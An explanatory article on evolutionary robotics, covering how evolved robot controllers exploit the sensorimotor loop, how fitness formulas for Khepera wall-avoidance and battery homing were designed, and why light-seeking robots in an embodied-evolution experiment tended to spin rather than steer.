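# How evolved robot controllers exploit the sensorimotor loop, and why designers rarely foresee it

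## Evolving robot controllers: the search, the score and the loop

Evolutionary robotics builds robot controllers by selection and random variation instead of by hand. A controller is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The engineer defines a numerical score for what the robot should do. A computer then generates many random controllers, tests each on the robot or in a simulation, and repeats the process with altered copies of the best. After tens or hundreds of generations, the remaining controllers often do the job well, though sometimes in odd ways. The robot's movements change what its sensors pick up next, and this closed sensorimotor loop allows solutions that nobody had in mind.

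In *Evolution of Embodied Intelligence*, Floreano, Mondada and colleagues trace the idea of evolving robot controllers to a 1984 thought experiment by the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg. Simple wheeled vehicles drive about on a table. Whenever one falls off, somebody copies one still on the table, occasionally making a wiring mistake. Mistakes spread if they help vehicles stay on the table longer, although nobody designed them.

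Experiments on real robots followed about ten years later. Three groups began the field in the early 1990s: Stefano Nolfi's at the Institute of Psychology in Rome, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada's at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Phil Husbands's at the University of Sussex. According to Floreano and colleagues, the Lausanne and Sussex teams reported the first successes in spring 1994, with robots whose evolved neural circuits let them move about in real environments.

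All three groups distrusted hand design, and from the start they wanted evolution to find solutions that no engineer would draw up. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) argued that the work of designing a controller from separate behaviour modules grows with the number of possible interactions between modules, which rises much faster than the number of modules. Ten modules make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and some of the interactions are hard to foresee because they run through the outside world. Selecting controllers by task score avoids this problem, because the experimenter need not assume anything about how the robot will achieve the behaviour. The Sussex group even wanted the search to work on neurons and connections, the lowest-level parts available, because a high-level programming language would bring in the designer's prejudices. The Lausanne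 group expected evolution to exploit the physical interaction between robot and world and so find much simpler circuits than engineers usually conceive. Biologists could then use these circuits as hypotheses about animals.

### One generation, step by step

Take a round robot with two wheels, a motor for each, and two sensors at the front, left and right, whose readings L and R rise from 0 towards 1 as a wall comes near. This is a stripped-down Khepera, the miniature robot on which much of the early work ran. The real one, as Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, describe it, measures 55 mm across, weighs 70 g and has eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back. About the simplest controller for the two-sensor version has six adjustable numbers:

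left wheel speed = p1 + p2·L + p3·R

right wheel speed = p4 + p5·L + p6·R

Evolutionary search sets these numbers as follows.

1. The computer writes the six numbers in a row. This string is the genotype; the controller that it encodes, together with the resulting behaviour, is the phenotype. For the first generation the computer draws every number at random, say for a hundred genotypes.
2. It loads one genotype into the robot, or into a simulated copy, and lets the robot drive for a set time.
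3. A fitness function turns the record of that drive into a single number, for instance the distance covered less a penalty for each collision.
4. When every genotype has had its turn, the computer keeps those with the highest fitness and discards the rest.
5. It fills the next generation with copies of the survivors. Mutation nudges some of the numbers at random. Crossover, where the experimenter uses it, swaps stretches of the string between two parents.
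6. The new generation goes back to step 2.

Suppose p1 and p4 are equal and positive, so that the robot drives straight ahead in the open, and p2 and p6 are zero. If p5 is negative, a wall on the left slows the right wheel and the robot turns right, away from the wall. If p3 equals p5, a wall on the right turns the robot left in the same way. But if this symmetrical robot meets a wall head-on, both wheels slow equally and it stalls. A mutation that makes p3 slightly stronger than p5 is enough to turn it out of the stall. The robot then drives on and scores higher, so the next generation holds more copies of the asymmetric controller, even though the score doesn't explicitly reward asymmetry.

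The figures for a real run were slightly larger. Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, started from 100 random genotypes and let the best 20 reproduce. The task was to clear an arena of small objects with a gripper. Each controller had fifteen trials of at most 200 actions, at a tenth of a second per action. Testing one controller took about 300 seconds on the physical robot and about 8 seconds in simulation, so one generation would have taken more than eight hours on the robot but less than fifteen minutes on the computer. Nolfi evolved the controllers in simulation and then downloaded them into the robot, and Meyer and colleagues found the same two stages in most of the work they surveyed. Simulation is faster, but the controllers also adapt to any errors in the simulated physics.

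### What goes into the score

The fitness function usually measures only what the robot did. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) tested how fast robots could move in a given direction. It ran each robot for 60 seconds and recorded its start point, end point, deviation from the target direction and path length. The fitness formula uses those quantities and nothing from inside the controller. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), which evolves controllers whose wiring changes as the simulated agent grows up, follows the same pattern. In one of its tasks, the reward at each step is how well the agent's heading lines up with a set direction, multiplied by its forward command. In another, the reward is the brightness at the spot the agent has just reached. The scores from all episodes and ages are then averaged together.

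### Robot and surroundings as two coupled systems

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, supplied the framework that makes the consequences plain. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by a fixed rule. Beer treats the robot (the "agent") as one such system and its environment as another, each acting on the other:

dx_A/dt = A(x_A; S(x_E))

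dx_E/dt = E(x_E; M(x_A))

Here x_A is the robot's internal state, such as the activity of each model neuron, and x_E is the state of its surroundings. For the two-wheeled robot, x_E includes the positions of the walls and the robot's position and heading, because these determine how near each sensor is to a wall. (One could equally treat the body as a third system.) The expressions on the left are rates of change. The function S gives the sensor readings that a state of the surroundings produces, and M gives the motor commands that an internal state produces. A and E are the rules by which the internal state and the surroundings change. The term after each semicolon is the input from the other system.

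Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, illustrates this kind of coupling with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weighted arms that regulates a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing higher and close the throttle, which slows the engine. Each machine's state, engine speed or arm angle, is an input to the other, so neither machine alone accounts for the steady speed.

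From a given starting point, the two equations produce a joint trajectory, the whole history of x_A and x_E together. Fitness is a function of that history, and usually only of its outward part: path, wheel speeds and sensor readings. Suppose two controllers start at the same spot in the same arena and produce the same wheel commands M(x_A) at every moment, though their neurons may do quite different things. The second equation then has the same input in both runs, so, noise aside, both robots follow the same path, get the same sensor readings and receive the same fitness. Selection therefore cannot favor one controller over the other, even if the experimenter set the task to obtain a map of the arena and one of the controllers contains nothing like a map.

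The two controllers' scores are equal only under the test conditions. In a different arena, the controllers might take different paths. Even in the same test, many different paths can add up to the same score. An experimenter who wants a particular mechanism could add a term to the score for the controller's internal workings, but would then have to know in advance what those workings should be, which is the requirement that evolving controllers was meant to avoid.

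*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) applied this view to a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. By changing the network's parameters, the algorithm had "to structure the dynamics of the entire coupled system" so that trials ended in the right place. Where a trial ended depended on the network, the body and the falling object together.

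### Controllers with and without memory

The six-number controller is reactive: its output depends only on the current sensor readings. Give it the same L and R twice and the wheels turn at the same speeds twice, whatever happened in between. It has no internal state, meaning activity inside the controller that persists over time and can affect later behaviour. In the coupled equations x_A drops out, because the motor commands are now a direct function of the readings, and what remains is

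dx_E/dt = E(x_E; M(S(x_E)))

This is still a dynamical system whose past affects its behaviour, because the robot's position and heading persist from one moment to the next and determine what it senses. Nolfi concluded that a mobile robot can produce sequences of behaviour without any form of memory. The two-wheeled robot can drive up to a wall, turn away, cross the arena and turn away from the next wall in a regular order, because each turn leaves it facing the place where the next one will happen. The arena's layout and the robot's heading set the order of these actions, which a designer might have stored as a list of steps.

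Feedback connections inside the network add internal state. Nolfi tried a simple version, in which the network copied the activity of two extra output units back to its inputs at the next time step. Much of the work on evolved agents uses a smoother kind, the continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), whose activity changes continuously. Beer gives the equation for each neuron i as

τ_i ds_i/dt = −s_i + Σ_j w_ji σ(g_j(s_j + θ_j)) + I_i

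The state s_i is the neuron's activity, and I_i is its external input, for instance from a sensor. The sum runs over all neurons j that feed into i, and w_ji is the strength of the connection from j to i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a neuron's output levels off at both ends. The bias θ_j shifts the point at which neuron j switches on, and the gain g_j sets how sharply it does so. The larger the time constant τ_i, the more slowly the neuron responds.

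Even a neuron with no connections to itself or other neurons has some memory, because its activity fades gradually, as e^(−t/τ), when its input drops to zero. With a time constant τ of one second, 37 per cent is left after one second and 14 per cent after two. A two-wheeled robot with such a neuron between sensor and motor can therefore keep turning for a while after the wall has gone out of range. A neuron that excites itself strongly enough can stay on after its input has gone, and a group of connected neurons can settle into a limit cycle, a repeating rhythm that it returns to after a small disturbance.

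An evolved CTRNN may not use these capacities. If its time constants are very short compared with the robot's movements, and its feedback is too weak to sustain activity by itself, the network settles almost at once to a state set by the current sensor readings, and is for practical purposes reactive. The experimenter has to analyse the evolved controller to find out whether it relies on internal state.

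### Describing behaviour from outside and from inside

"Avoids walls" is what Nolfi, borrowing a distinction from Sharkey and Heemskerk, calls a distal description. It sums up, in an observer's everyday terms, the result of many turns of the sensorimotor loop. A proximal description states how the robot responds to each sensory situation. For the two-wheeled robot, it might include "with L at 0.6 and R at 0.1, left wheel at 8, right wheel at 2", with a similar entry for every other combination of readings that can occur. The proximal description covers only the controller's side of the loop, while the distal description also depends on the arena and on where the sensors and wheels are placed. A robot with a short proximal description can therefore behave in ways that look complicated from outside.

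The entries in the proximal description also differ in importance. Some combinations of sensor readings never occur because the robot's own movements prevent them, so chance, not selection, determines the responses to them. Other responses, such as the one that gets the robot out of a corner, may determine the outcome of the whole run.

Designers state their aims in distal terms, and many also divide the controller that way, with one module for approaching and another for avoiding. Nolfi let evolution decide how to divide the work of clearing the arena among the available modules. These networks did better than those with modules he had laid out in advance, and he found no match between the evolved modules and behaviours such as finding an object or avoiding a wall. More generally, Nolfi and Floreano write in a short introduction to the field that it is hard to predict behaviour from the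 rules that govern the interaction, or to work back from a desired behaviour to the rules that would produce it.

### Three kinds of unintended solution

An unintended solution is a high-scoring behaviour that the designer did not have in mind, whether or not it does the job. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) sorts 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field into four groups. One group, resemblance to living things, has little relevance to robot control. Each of the other three calls for a different response from the designer.

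In some cases the score does not measure what the designer wants. If the designer wants the two-wheeled robot to explore but rewards it for distance driven, a robot that circles endlessly in the middle of the arena gets the top score. The search has worked correctly and the simulator may be flawless, but the fitness function is wrong.

In other cases, the controller exploits a bug. If a simulator checks for collisions only ten times a second, a fast enough robot can pass through a wall between checks, and controllers that do this will multiply. Lehman and colleagues also include hardware bugs in this category. Simulator exploits are a narrower group. They work only because of an error or simplification in the simulated physics, and they fail on a real robot. They are an extreme case of the reality gap, the loss of performance when a controller developed in simulation runs on a physical machine.

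Other solutions are valid but unforeseen. For example, a reactive robot can cover a whole arena by leaving each wall at a slightly different angle from the one at which it arrived, even though the designer expected the task to require a map. The robot does what the designer wanted, and it does so on real hardware too.

A single behaviour can fit more than one category, as when a badly chosen score rewards exploiting a simulator bug. Running the controller on a real robot, or in a corrected simulator, shows whether it depends on a bug. It is harder to tell whether the score missed the aim, because that depends on what the designer wanted, which may be recorded only in the fitness function. Surprise is also subjective, as Lehman and colleagues acknowledge. They define it as an outcome that differs significantly from the experimenter's expectations, so the evidence that nobody foresaw a solution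 is usually the experimenter's own report.

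## Khepera robots rewarded for driving without hitting walls

In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) started with the standard mobile robotics task of moving continuously without hitting anything. They were not certain that evolution would work on a real robot, and for this task they had a good hand-designed controller for comparison. They ran the entire search on one physical Khepera, so the controllers could not exploit errors in a simulator.

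The robot drove round a closed loop of corridor, about 80 by 50 cm on the outside, with polystyrene walls and several sharp corners. The corridor was only 8 to 12 cm wide, so some of the robot's sensors were slightly active most of the time. A cable powered the robot and connected it to a workstation a few rooms away, which ran the neural network and the genetic algorithm.

The network had eight inputs, one for each infrared sensor, and two outputs, one for each wheel. The outputs also fed back into the output layer at the next time step, which gave the network a little internal state. Twenty numbers set all the connection strengths and thresholds. Each generation had 80 networks. Each network drove the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The computer then sent random speeds to the wheels for five seconds so that the next network would not start where the last one had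 got stuck. Each generation therefore took about 39 minutes, as Floreano and Mondada report, and 100 generations took about 65 hours.

By about the fiftieth generation, the best robots completed laps of the corridor smoothly, without touching the walls or turning back. Repeated runs gave the same result. The best controllers also worked in sunlight, among objects of other shapes and colours, and on other Kheperas whose sensors responded slightly differently.

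### The score, term by term

At each step the robot earned

Φ = V · (1 − √Δv) · (1 − i)

All three variables run from 0 to 1. V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, so it is zero when both wheels turn equally fast in the same direction. The last variable, i, is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises as the robot nears a wall. The computer averaged Φ over the robot's life. Every quantity came from the robot, so the experiment needed no outside observer.

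The paper gives the ranges of V and Δv but not the formulas behind them. A reading that fits is to express the left and right wheel speeds, l and r, as fractions of the maximum, from −1 to +1. Then V = (|l| + |r|)/2 and Δv = |l − r|/2, which gives these scores:

| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Full score | Without V | Without 1 − √Δv | Without 1 − i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight in the open at full speed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
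| Spinning on the spot in the open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressing against a wall, wheels slipping | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because the terms are multiplied, a zero in any one makes the whole score zero, and only driving straight avoids all three zeros. If any term were removed, a useless behaviour would score as well as driving straight. In the real corridor it would score higher, because no robot can drive straight there for long. Each bend lowers the moving robot's score, while a robot that stands still or spins in a clear spot gets the same score at every step.

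Floreano, in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, names the same winning strategies. Without the speed term, the best strategy is to stand still far from a wall. Without the straightness term, it is to spin fast on the spot, and without the sensor term, it is to drive straight ahead at full speed until the robot crashes. The crashing robot is the least certain winner because its score depends on what its wheels do after the crash. It keeps scoring if they slip, but if they stall, V drops to zero and a robot that scraped along the walls without getting stuck would beat it.

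Mondada and Floreano report in *Evolution of neural control structures* (1995) that they first used the score V(1 − i), which seemed the best measure of what they wanted. The robots that evolved drove in circles slightly smaller than the widest open space in the arena, with their wheels turning fast and the walls at a distance. Mondada and Floreano called this very smart, but "not the behavior that we desired". They then added the straightness term and tried several variants before settling on the square root.

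The square root sharply lowers the score for even a gentle curve. Suppose one wheel runs at full speed and the other at 80 per cent, with no wall near. V is 0.9 and Δv is 0.1. Under the first version of the score, this robot scores 0.9, nearly as much as one driving straight. A factor of (1 − Δv) would reduce that to 0.81, but (1 − √Δv) reduces it to 0.62.

Even with all three terms, most robots in the first generations rotated on the spot, which earns zero. The best ones crept straight ahead at about 2 mm per second, which earns at most 0.025. After the fiftieth generation, only speed still improved.

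### What evolved without a term of its own

The robot's speed in open stretches stopped rising at 48 mm per second, though the motors could do 80 and the score rewarded speed. Another hundred generations did not change this. The limit came from how often the controller read its sensors. At full speed the robot covers 24 mm between readings, and the sensors detect a wall only from about 5 cm, so it gets about two readings before hitting the wall. At 48 mm per second it gets about three. The narrowest passages leave little more than a centimetre on either side of the robot.

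Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, report a direct test of this explanation: when the experimenters raised the speed artificially, the robots collided often. (The published accounts differ on the cruising speed itself, from about half to three quarters of the maximum.)

The robots also evolved a preferred direction of travel. Khepera is round, its wheels turn equally well both ways, and the formula scores forward and backward travel the same, but in all three runs the population soon consisted of robots that drove with the six-sensor side first. Robots that led with the two-sensor side got stuck in corners they could not detect. These robots show why the score needs V as well as i. When no sensor faces the wall, i stays low, but the stalled wheels still lower the score.

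In later experiments on the same robot, evolution favoured driving backward, with fewer sensors facing the direction of travel. In the homing experiment described below, the best robot travelled backward most of the time, at nearly full speed, in a plain rectangular arena without narrow passages. Mondada and Floreano also fitted a Khepera with a gripper and scored it only on the number of balls it picked up. The best of these robots backed up until it detected something and then turned round to grip it, because the gripper's arms blocked its front sensors. The direction and speed that evolved in the corridor therefore seem to have depended on the corridor as well as on the sensors.

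A third unrequested feature was the ability to get out of corners. The hand-designed controller, a version of one of Braitenberg's vehicles, stalled like the symmetrical two-sensor robot described earlier whenever matching sensors on the left and right were equally active. The evolved robots never got stuck this way, because their feedback connections made the wheel speeds depend on both previous actions and current readings. Floreano and Mondada count this as an advantage of evolution over hand design, but the comparison is partly between two kinds of network, since the hand-designed one was perfectly symmetrical and had no feedback connections. An engineer who had noticed the problem could have made the network slightly asymmetrical.

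### A battery, a charger and a shorter formula

Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, then went back to V(1 − i), the formula that had produced robots driving in circles. Instead of adding a term, they changed the robot and its surroundings to test whether a simpler score and a richer environment would produce more complex behaviour.

The new arena measured 40 by 45 cm and stood in a dark room. A small tower of lamps in one corner shone over a black patch of floor, which had a radius of about 8 cm and covered roughly 3 per cent of the arena. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds, and driving onto the black patch refilled it at once. With the real battery and charger, the run would have taken about six years. Besides the eight proximity sensors, the robot had two sensors for ambient light, one for the brightness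 of the floor and one for the battery level. These twelve inputs fed five hidden units, which had feedback connections among them and drove the two wheels. The network had 102 adjustable numbers.

Each robot lived until its battery ran out or until it had taken 150 steps. The computer added up V(1 − i) over the robot's life, counted steps on the black patch as zero, and divided the total by 150 however long the robot had lived. The formula has no term for the charger, but recharging can greatly raise a robot's score by giving it more steps. A robot that circles perfectly in the middle of the arena and never recharges gets 50 steps and can score no more than one third. A robot that recharges twice gets all 150. If it spends ten of them on the patch, it beats the perfect circler as long as it averages more than about 0.36 per step elsewhere. A robot that crosses the patch by accident also gains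 extra steps, so selection could favor even the first clumsy visits.

Evolution ran for ten days and 240 generations of 100 robots. The experimenters intervened only to replace blown bulbs. From about generation 150, the best robots lived the full 150 steps and spent about 90 per cent of their time away from the charger. The best robot of the last generation crossed the arena in long, nearly straight runs and turned sharply at the walls. It returned to the charger when its battery was down to about a tenth, some five steps from empty, and stayed only long enough to turn and leave. From a few starting positions it missed the charger on the first approach, mostly by a few millimetres, but once it had found the charger it always returned successfully. A second run from different random weights reached similar performance in 150 generations.

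### Evidence for an internal map

Floreano and Mondada recorded the best robot's position with a laser device while logging the activity of every hidden unit. They concluded that the robot relied on an evolved internal representation of the arena.

The tests are convincing evidence that the robot's behaviour depended on its battery level. From four positions equally far from the charger, the robot avoided the black patch when its battery was full and drove straight to the patch when the battery was nearly empty. The activity of one hidden unit stayed low for most of each run, then rose steadily from when the battery was low until the robot reached the charger. Mondada and Floreano add that the battery level at which the robot headed back to the charger varied with its location.

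The evidence for a map comes mainly from the same hidden unit. The experimenters placed the robot at regularly spaced points, facing towards the light or away from it, with a full or a low battery, and plotted the unit's activity. The activity varied smoothly across the arena and changed with the direction the robot faced, and the plots showed a recognisable area around the charger. Floreano and Mondada compared this with head-direction cells and with place cells in the rat's hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

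The way the researchers made the plots weakens that conclusion. They held the feedback signals at a fixed average and took one reading at each point, so the unit's activity depended only on what the sensors picked up at that moment. The light reaching the sensors changes gradually with distance from the lamp and varies with the direction the robot faces, so a unit with input from the light sensors would produce a smooth, direction-dependent plot in any case. The plots show that the unit received information about position, but not that the network had stored a layout of the arena.

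The robot certainly needed the lamp to reach the charger. With the light off, it still turned at the walls, but when its battery ran low it went round in circles in the middle of the arena. In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano moved the light to another corner and left the charger where it was. The robot drove to the light and stayed near it until its battery was empty. A robot using a map anchored to the lamp would fail in this way, but so would one following the much simpler rule of heading for the light when its battery is low. Such a rule could even account for the timing of the robot's return if dimmer light made it turn back earlier.

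When Floreano let evolution continue with the light in its new place, performance recovered within about 20 generations. With the light in the corner opposite the charger, the best robots recovered almost immediately. He suggests that changes to a few connections had reversed the internal map. A reversed response to light, which would make the robot head away from the lamp, would explain the quick recovery equally well.

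The network did use its feedback connections. When the experimenters cut them, the robot could not even navigate properly, and in normal operation the same readings could lead to different actions depending on what had gone before. That is evidence of internal state, which a robot can have without having a map. (Cutting the connections also changes the total input to every hidden unit, so the damage may not be due to lost memory alone.)

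### How much of the homing was planned

The circling robots were an unintended solution. The experimenters wrote a scoring formula they thought was right, got a different behaviour from the one they wanted, and changed the formula. Homing, by contrast, was the result Floreano and Mondada hoped for. They put a charger in the arena, marked it with the only light in the room, gave the robot sensors for light, floor and battery, and let it keep adding to its score after recharging. Floreano and Keller later described the arrangement as one made "to mimic a situation selecting for homing ability". Even so, the experimenters recognised beforehand that the robots might instead drive in fast circles in the middle of the arena.

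The designers did not plan the robot's late return to the charger, its avoidance of the charger when the battery was full, or the division of work among its hidden units. Some of this mechanism is still open to interpretation.

Floreano presents the method as a way to reduce human design, because the environment supplies the selection pressure and the score can stay simple. Mondada and Floreano go further, arguing that the need for a detailed score often comes from misconceiving the problem. They are right that nobody had to specify a route, a battery threshold or a turning manoeuvre. But the experimenters still had to know which surroundings would make homing advantageous, and much of the design work went into the arena and the battery instead of the scoring formula.

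Small changes to that arena could also disrupt homing. When Floreano and Mondada put small round obstacles in it from the start, the robots did not learn to reach the charger regularly. Adding the obstacles only after homing had evolved worked somewhat better, but after almost 1,000 hours the best robots could still reach the charger from very few starting positions.

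## Light-seeking robots that spin instead of steering

The homing Khepera may have done little more than head for a lamp when its battery ran low. In *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002), reaching a lamp was the whole task. The controllers were so small that one can count every possible controller. The researchers also designed a sensible one by hand for comparison, but evolution often produced a quite different one.

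The eight robots were built from plastic food containers and Lego motors, and each was 12 cm across with two light sensors. They shared a pen of 130 by 200 cm with a lamp in the middle, and drew power from strips of steel tape on the floor. When a robot reached the lamp, a built-in routine sent it to a random place at the edge of the pen, where it started again. Another routine turned a robot by a random amount if its sensor readings had stopped changing, on the assumption that it was stuck.

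The robots ran the search themselves, without a central computer. Each robot carried one controller and an "energy" count between 10 and 255, which went up by 127 whenever the robot reached the lamp. Now and then the robot broadcast one of its controller's numbers, sometimes slightly mutated, to any other robot within about 4 cm. Each broadcast used one unit of energy. Robots with more energy broadcast more often and accepted fewer numbers from others. At an energy of 200, a robot used about 78 per cent of its chances to broadcast and about 22 per cent of its chances to accept. Numbers from successful robots' controllers therefore spread through the group. Watson and colleagues named the method embodied evolution, and *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews the research that followed.

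Only arrivals at the lamp earned energy. The Khepera formula gave nothing for spinning, but here a robot could take any path it liked.

### Braitenberg's crossed wires

One of Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles has two light sensors and two wheels, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. If L and R are the light readings and k is the strength of the connection, then

left wheel speed = k·R

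right wheel speed = k·L

A lamp on the left makes L larger than R, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. When the lamp is straight ahead, the readings are equal and the vehicle drives straight. Both readings grow as it gets closer, so it speeds up. Without the crossing, the vehicle turns away from the lamp. Braitenberg called the crossed version aggression and the uncrossed one fear, according to the robotics chapter *Braitenberg Vehicles*. Lehman and colleagues, including Watson, write that the original question was whether evolution would find the crossed wiring.

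The real robots could manage only a coarse version of it. Their controllers received a single bit instead of the two brightness readings. The bit was 1 if the left sensor was brighter and 0 otherwise. Four weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7, turned this bit into wheel speeds. Two set the speeds when the bit was 0, and the network added the other two when it was 1. The controller had no memory, so each robot had two fixed pairs of wheel speeds and drove along one of two fixed curves, depending on which sensor was brighter.

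Watson and colleagues designed a controller they called "swagger", tuning its weights by hand and keeping the best they found. It made the robot curve right when the lamp was on the right and left when it was on the left, so that the robot wove towards the light. They intended its performance as an upper bound for the evolved controllers.

### What evolved

Evolution produced several other ways of reaching the lamp. The wheel speeds below are invented examples, but the four weights can produce all of them. A negative number means the wheel turns backwards.

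| Behaviour | Left and right wheels, lamp on the right | Left and right wheels, lamp on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Swagger | 6, 2 (curves right) | 2, 6 (curves left) |
| Reversing into the light | −6, −2 | −2, −6 |
| "Back-stitch" | −1, −4 (backs up, turning right) | 2, 3 (drives forward, curving left) |
| Looping | 2, 7 (tight left turn) | 5, 7 (wide left turn) |

The looping robot always turns the same way and changes only the radius of its turn. Watson and colleagues report that the whole group of robots converged on this behaviour in many of the runs. The back-stitching robot corrects its heading by reversing along a small arc. The robots sometimes drove to the lamp entirely in reverse, which Lehman and colleagues describe as certainly unexpected.

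The reversing results from the one-bit input, which gives the side on which the lamp lies but not whether it is in front or behind. If you flip the sign of every weight in a swagger controller, you get a robot that swings its tail towards the lamp and backs into it, as the first two rows of the table show. Front and back are interchangeable to the controller, and nothing in the energy rule favoured arriving nose first.

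Each run lasted 140 minutes. Within the first twenty, the evolving group averaged four arrivals a minute, or one every two minutes for each robot, although all the weights started at zero and no robot could move at first. The group eventually overtook the hand-designed controller. Watson and colleagues tested each method six times and give a probability of 0.935 that evolution did better, using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two sets of results by their order. That is suggestive but just below the usual standard of 0.95. The average also covers every evolved run, including any that didn't end in looping, so it doesn't directly compare spinning with steering.

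### How a spinning robot gets anywhere

A robot that turns at a constant rate moves in a circle and ends up where it started. To approach a lamp, the robot has to turn more slowly while facing the lamp than while facing away, so that it spends more of each turn moving toward the light.

Suppose the robot drives at a constant speed v and turns at the rate w(1 + e cos θ), where θ is its heading relative to the lamp (zero means facing it) and e sets how uneven the turning is. If e is negative, the robot turns most slowly when it faces the lamp. Turning through a small angle dθ takes a time of dθ / (w(1 + e cos θ)), which is roughly (1 − e cos θ) dθ / w when e is small. During that time the robot approaches the lamp at the speed v cos θ. Adding this up over a full turn gives

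drift per turn ≈ (v/w) ∫ (cos θ − e cos² θ) dθ = −π e v / w

The cos θ term cancels over the turn because the robot faces away from the lamp as much as toward it. The cos² θ term is never negative, so its effect accumulates.

With illustrative values rather than measurements from the robots, a robot with v = 10 cm per second, one turn per second and e = −0.2 gets about 1 cm closer to the lamp with each turn. It drives about 10 cm per turn, so it approaches at only a tenth of its driving speed. More uneven turning makes the approach much faster. At e = −0.8 the approximation no longer holds, but the exact integral gives an approach at half the driving speed. A strongly uneven spinner can therefore reach the lamp sooner than a steering robot that has to drive slowly.

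This calculation assumes that the robot can tell facing the lamp from facing away, but Watson and colleagues' robots received only a signal that the lamp was to the left or right. If the readings were perfect and instant, that signal wouldn't be enough to bring a robot closer to the lamp. The looping robot in the table always turns left, on a wide arc while the lamp is on its left and on a tight one while the lamp is on its right. It switches arcs when it points straight at the lamp or straight away from it. At those moments, the line between robot and lamp is a tangent to the circle the robot is driving on. The two tangents from a point to a circle are equally long, so the robot would finish each arc exactly as far from the lamp as it began and move around the lamp forever without getting closer.

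A slight delay changes this. If the robot notices the switch late, it stays on the wide arc for a moment after its nose has passed the lamp, and on the tight arc for a moment after it has pointed directly away. The wide arc then includes more of the headings that point towards the lamp, and the robot drifts inwards. With the same illustrative speed, turning 20 per cent slower on one side and 20 per cent faster on the other, and a delay of a twelfth of a turn, it gets about 0.7 cm closer per turn. (A robot that always turned left but had the wide and tight arcs the other way round would drift outwards.)

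The real robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a delay of this sort probably contributed to the drift. Shading may also have contributed. The bit was 0 whenever the two readings were equal, so a robot whose body shaded both sensors as it faced away would have stayed on the tight arc for longer. Watson and colleagues didn't analyse the drift, and their results don't show how much either effect mattered.

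### How many of the possible controllers spin

Lehman and colleagues say spinning is frequent partly because of its share of the search space, the set of all controllers that the weights can produce. They report that spinning takes up an extremely large part of this space, while Braitenberg's solution takes up a relatively tiny part because it needs a delicate balance between turning slightly one way and slightly the other. A search that changes weights at random is more likely to find a common kind of controller than a rare one, and a small mutation is less likely to destroy the common kind. Watson and colleagues had suggested both points in 2002, but only as possibilities.

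Four weights of sixteen values each give 16⁴ = 65,536 controllers, few enough to check the claim by counting. If each wheel's speed follows its command, 45,800 of them, or 70 per cent, turn the same way whichever sensor is brighter. Another 13,160, or 20 per cent, turn opposite ways depending on which sensor is brighter. The rest drive straight or stand still in at least one of these cases. The count supports the claim that a large share of controllers spin, although many of these spin on the spot or drift the wrong way and would find the lamp only by accident.

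Whether steering is rare depends on how strictly one defines it. Half of the 20 per cent turn towards the lamp's side and half away from it, and many would steer badly. If the left and right curves have to be exact mirror images, as in the swagger row of the table, only 168 controllers qualify, about one in 390. But a robot can weave towards a lamp with somewhat unequal curves, so the share of workable steering controllers lies between one in 390 and 20 per cent, and "tiny" describes the textbook version better than steering in general.

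The starting point probably mattered as well. The search began with every weight at zero and changed a weight by at most one per mutation, rather than drawing controllers at random from the whole space. A single mutation is enough to make a robot drive in a circle, and two can make the circle uneven. The simplest controller that turns towards the lamp on both sides needs three. Spinning was therefore easy to reach from the start, whatever its share of all possible controllers. Watson and colleagues' hardware couldn't record which robot passed which number to which, so nobody can trace the path the search took.

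### Speed, mismatched robots and corners

Looping was a common solution, and Watson and colleagues also expected selection to favour it because it seemed to perform better. They listed several possible reasons for this as questions for later work. Sixteen years later, Lehman and colleagues presented much the same reasons as findings made "after some analysis", but didn't describe the analysis or give figures.

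Speed is the explanation with the best evidence. Watson and colleagues had trouble tuning the swagger controller, because a fast robot travelled too far before it detected that the lamp had changed sides, and sometimes it missed the lamp completely. The swagger worked only below the motors' top speed, and they saw looping robots drive faster than the fastest swagger that worked. Similarly, the Khepera in the corridor could drive only as fast as its sensor readings allowed. The geometry also fits, because a late reading makes a steering robot overshoot, while a looping robot may need the delay to get closer at all. Still, Watson and colleagues did not test the effect of speed. Running both kinds of controller on the same robots at the same speeds would show whether speed accounts for the difference.

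Differences between the robots are a plausible reason, but neither paper reports a measurement. The eight home-made robots had slightly different motors and sensors, and weights that evolved on one soon spread to others, which favoured controllers that worked on all eight. A slightly weak motor upsets the balance between two opposite curves that a swagger controller relies on, but a robot in a tight spin keeps spinning, in circles of a different size. Watson and colleagues could have tested this by running one looping controller and one swagger controller on every robot and comparing how much each controller's arrival rate varied.

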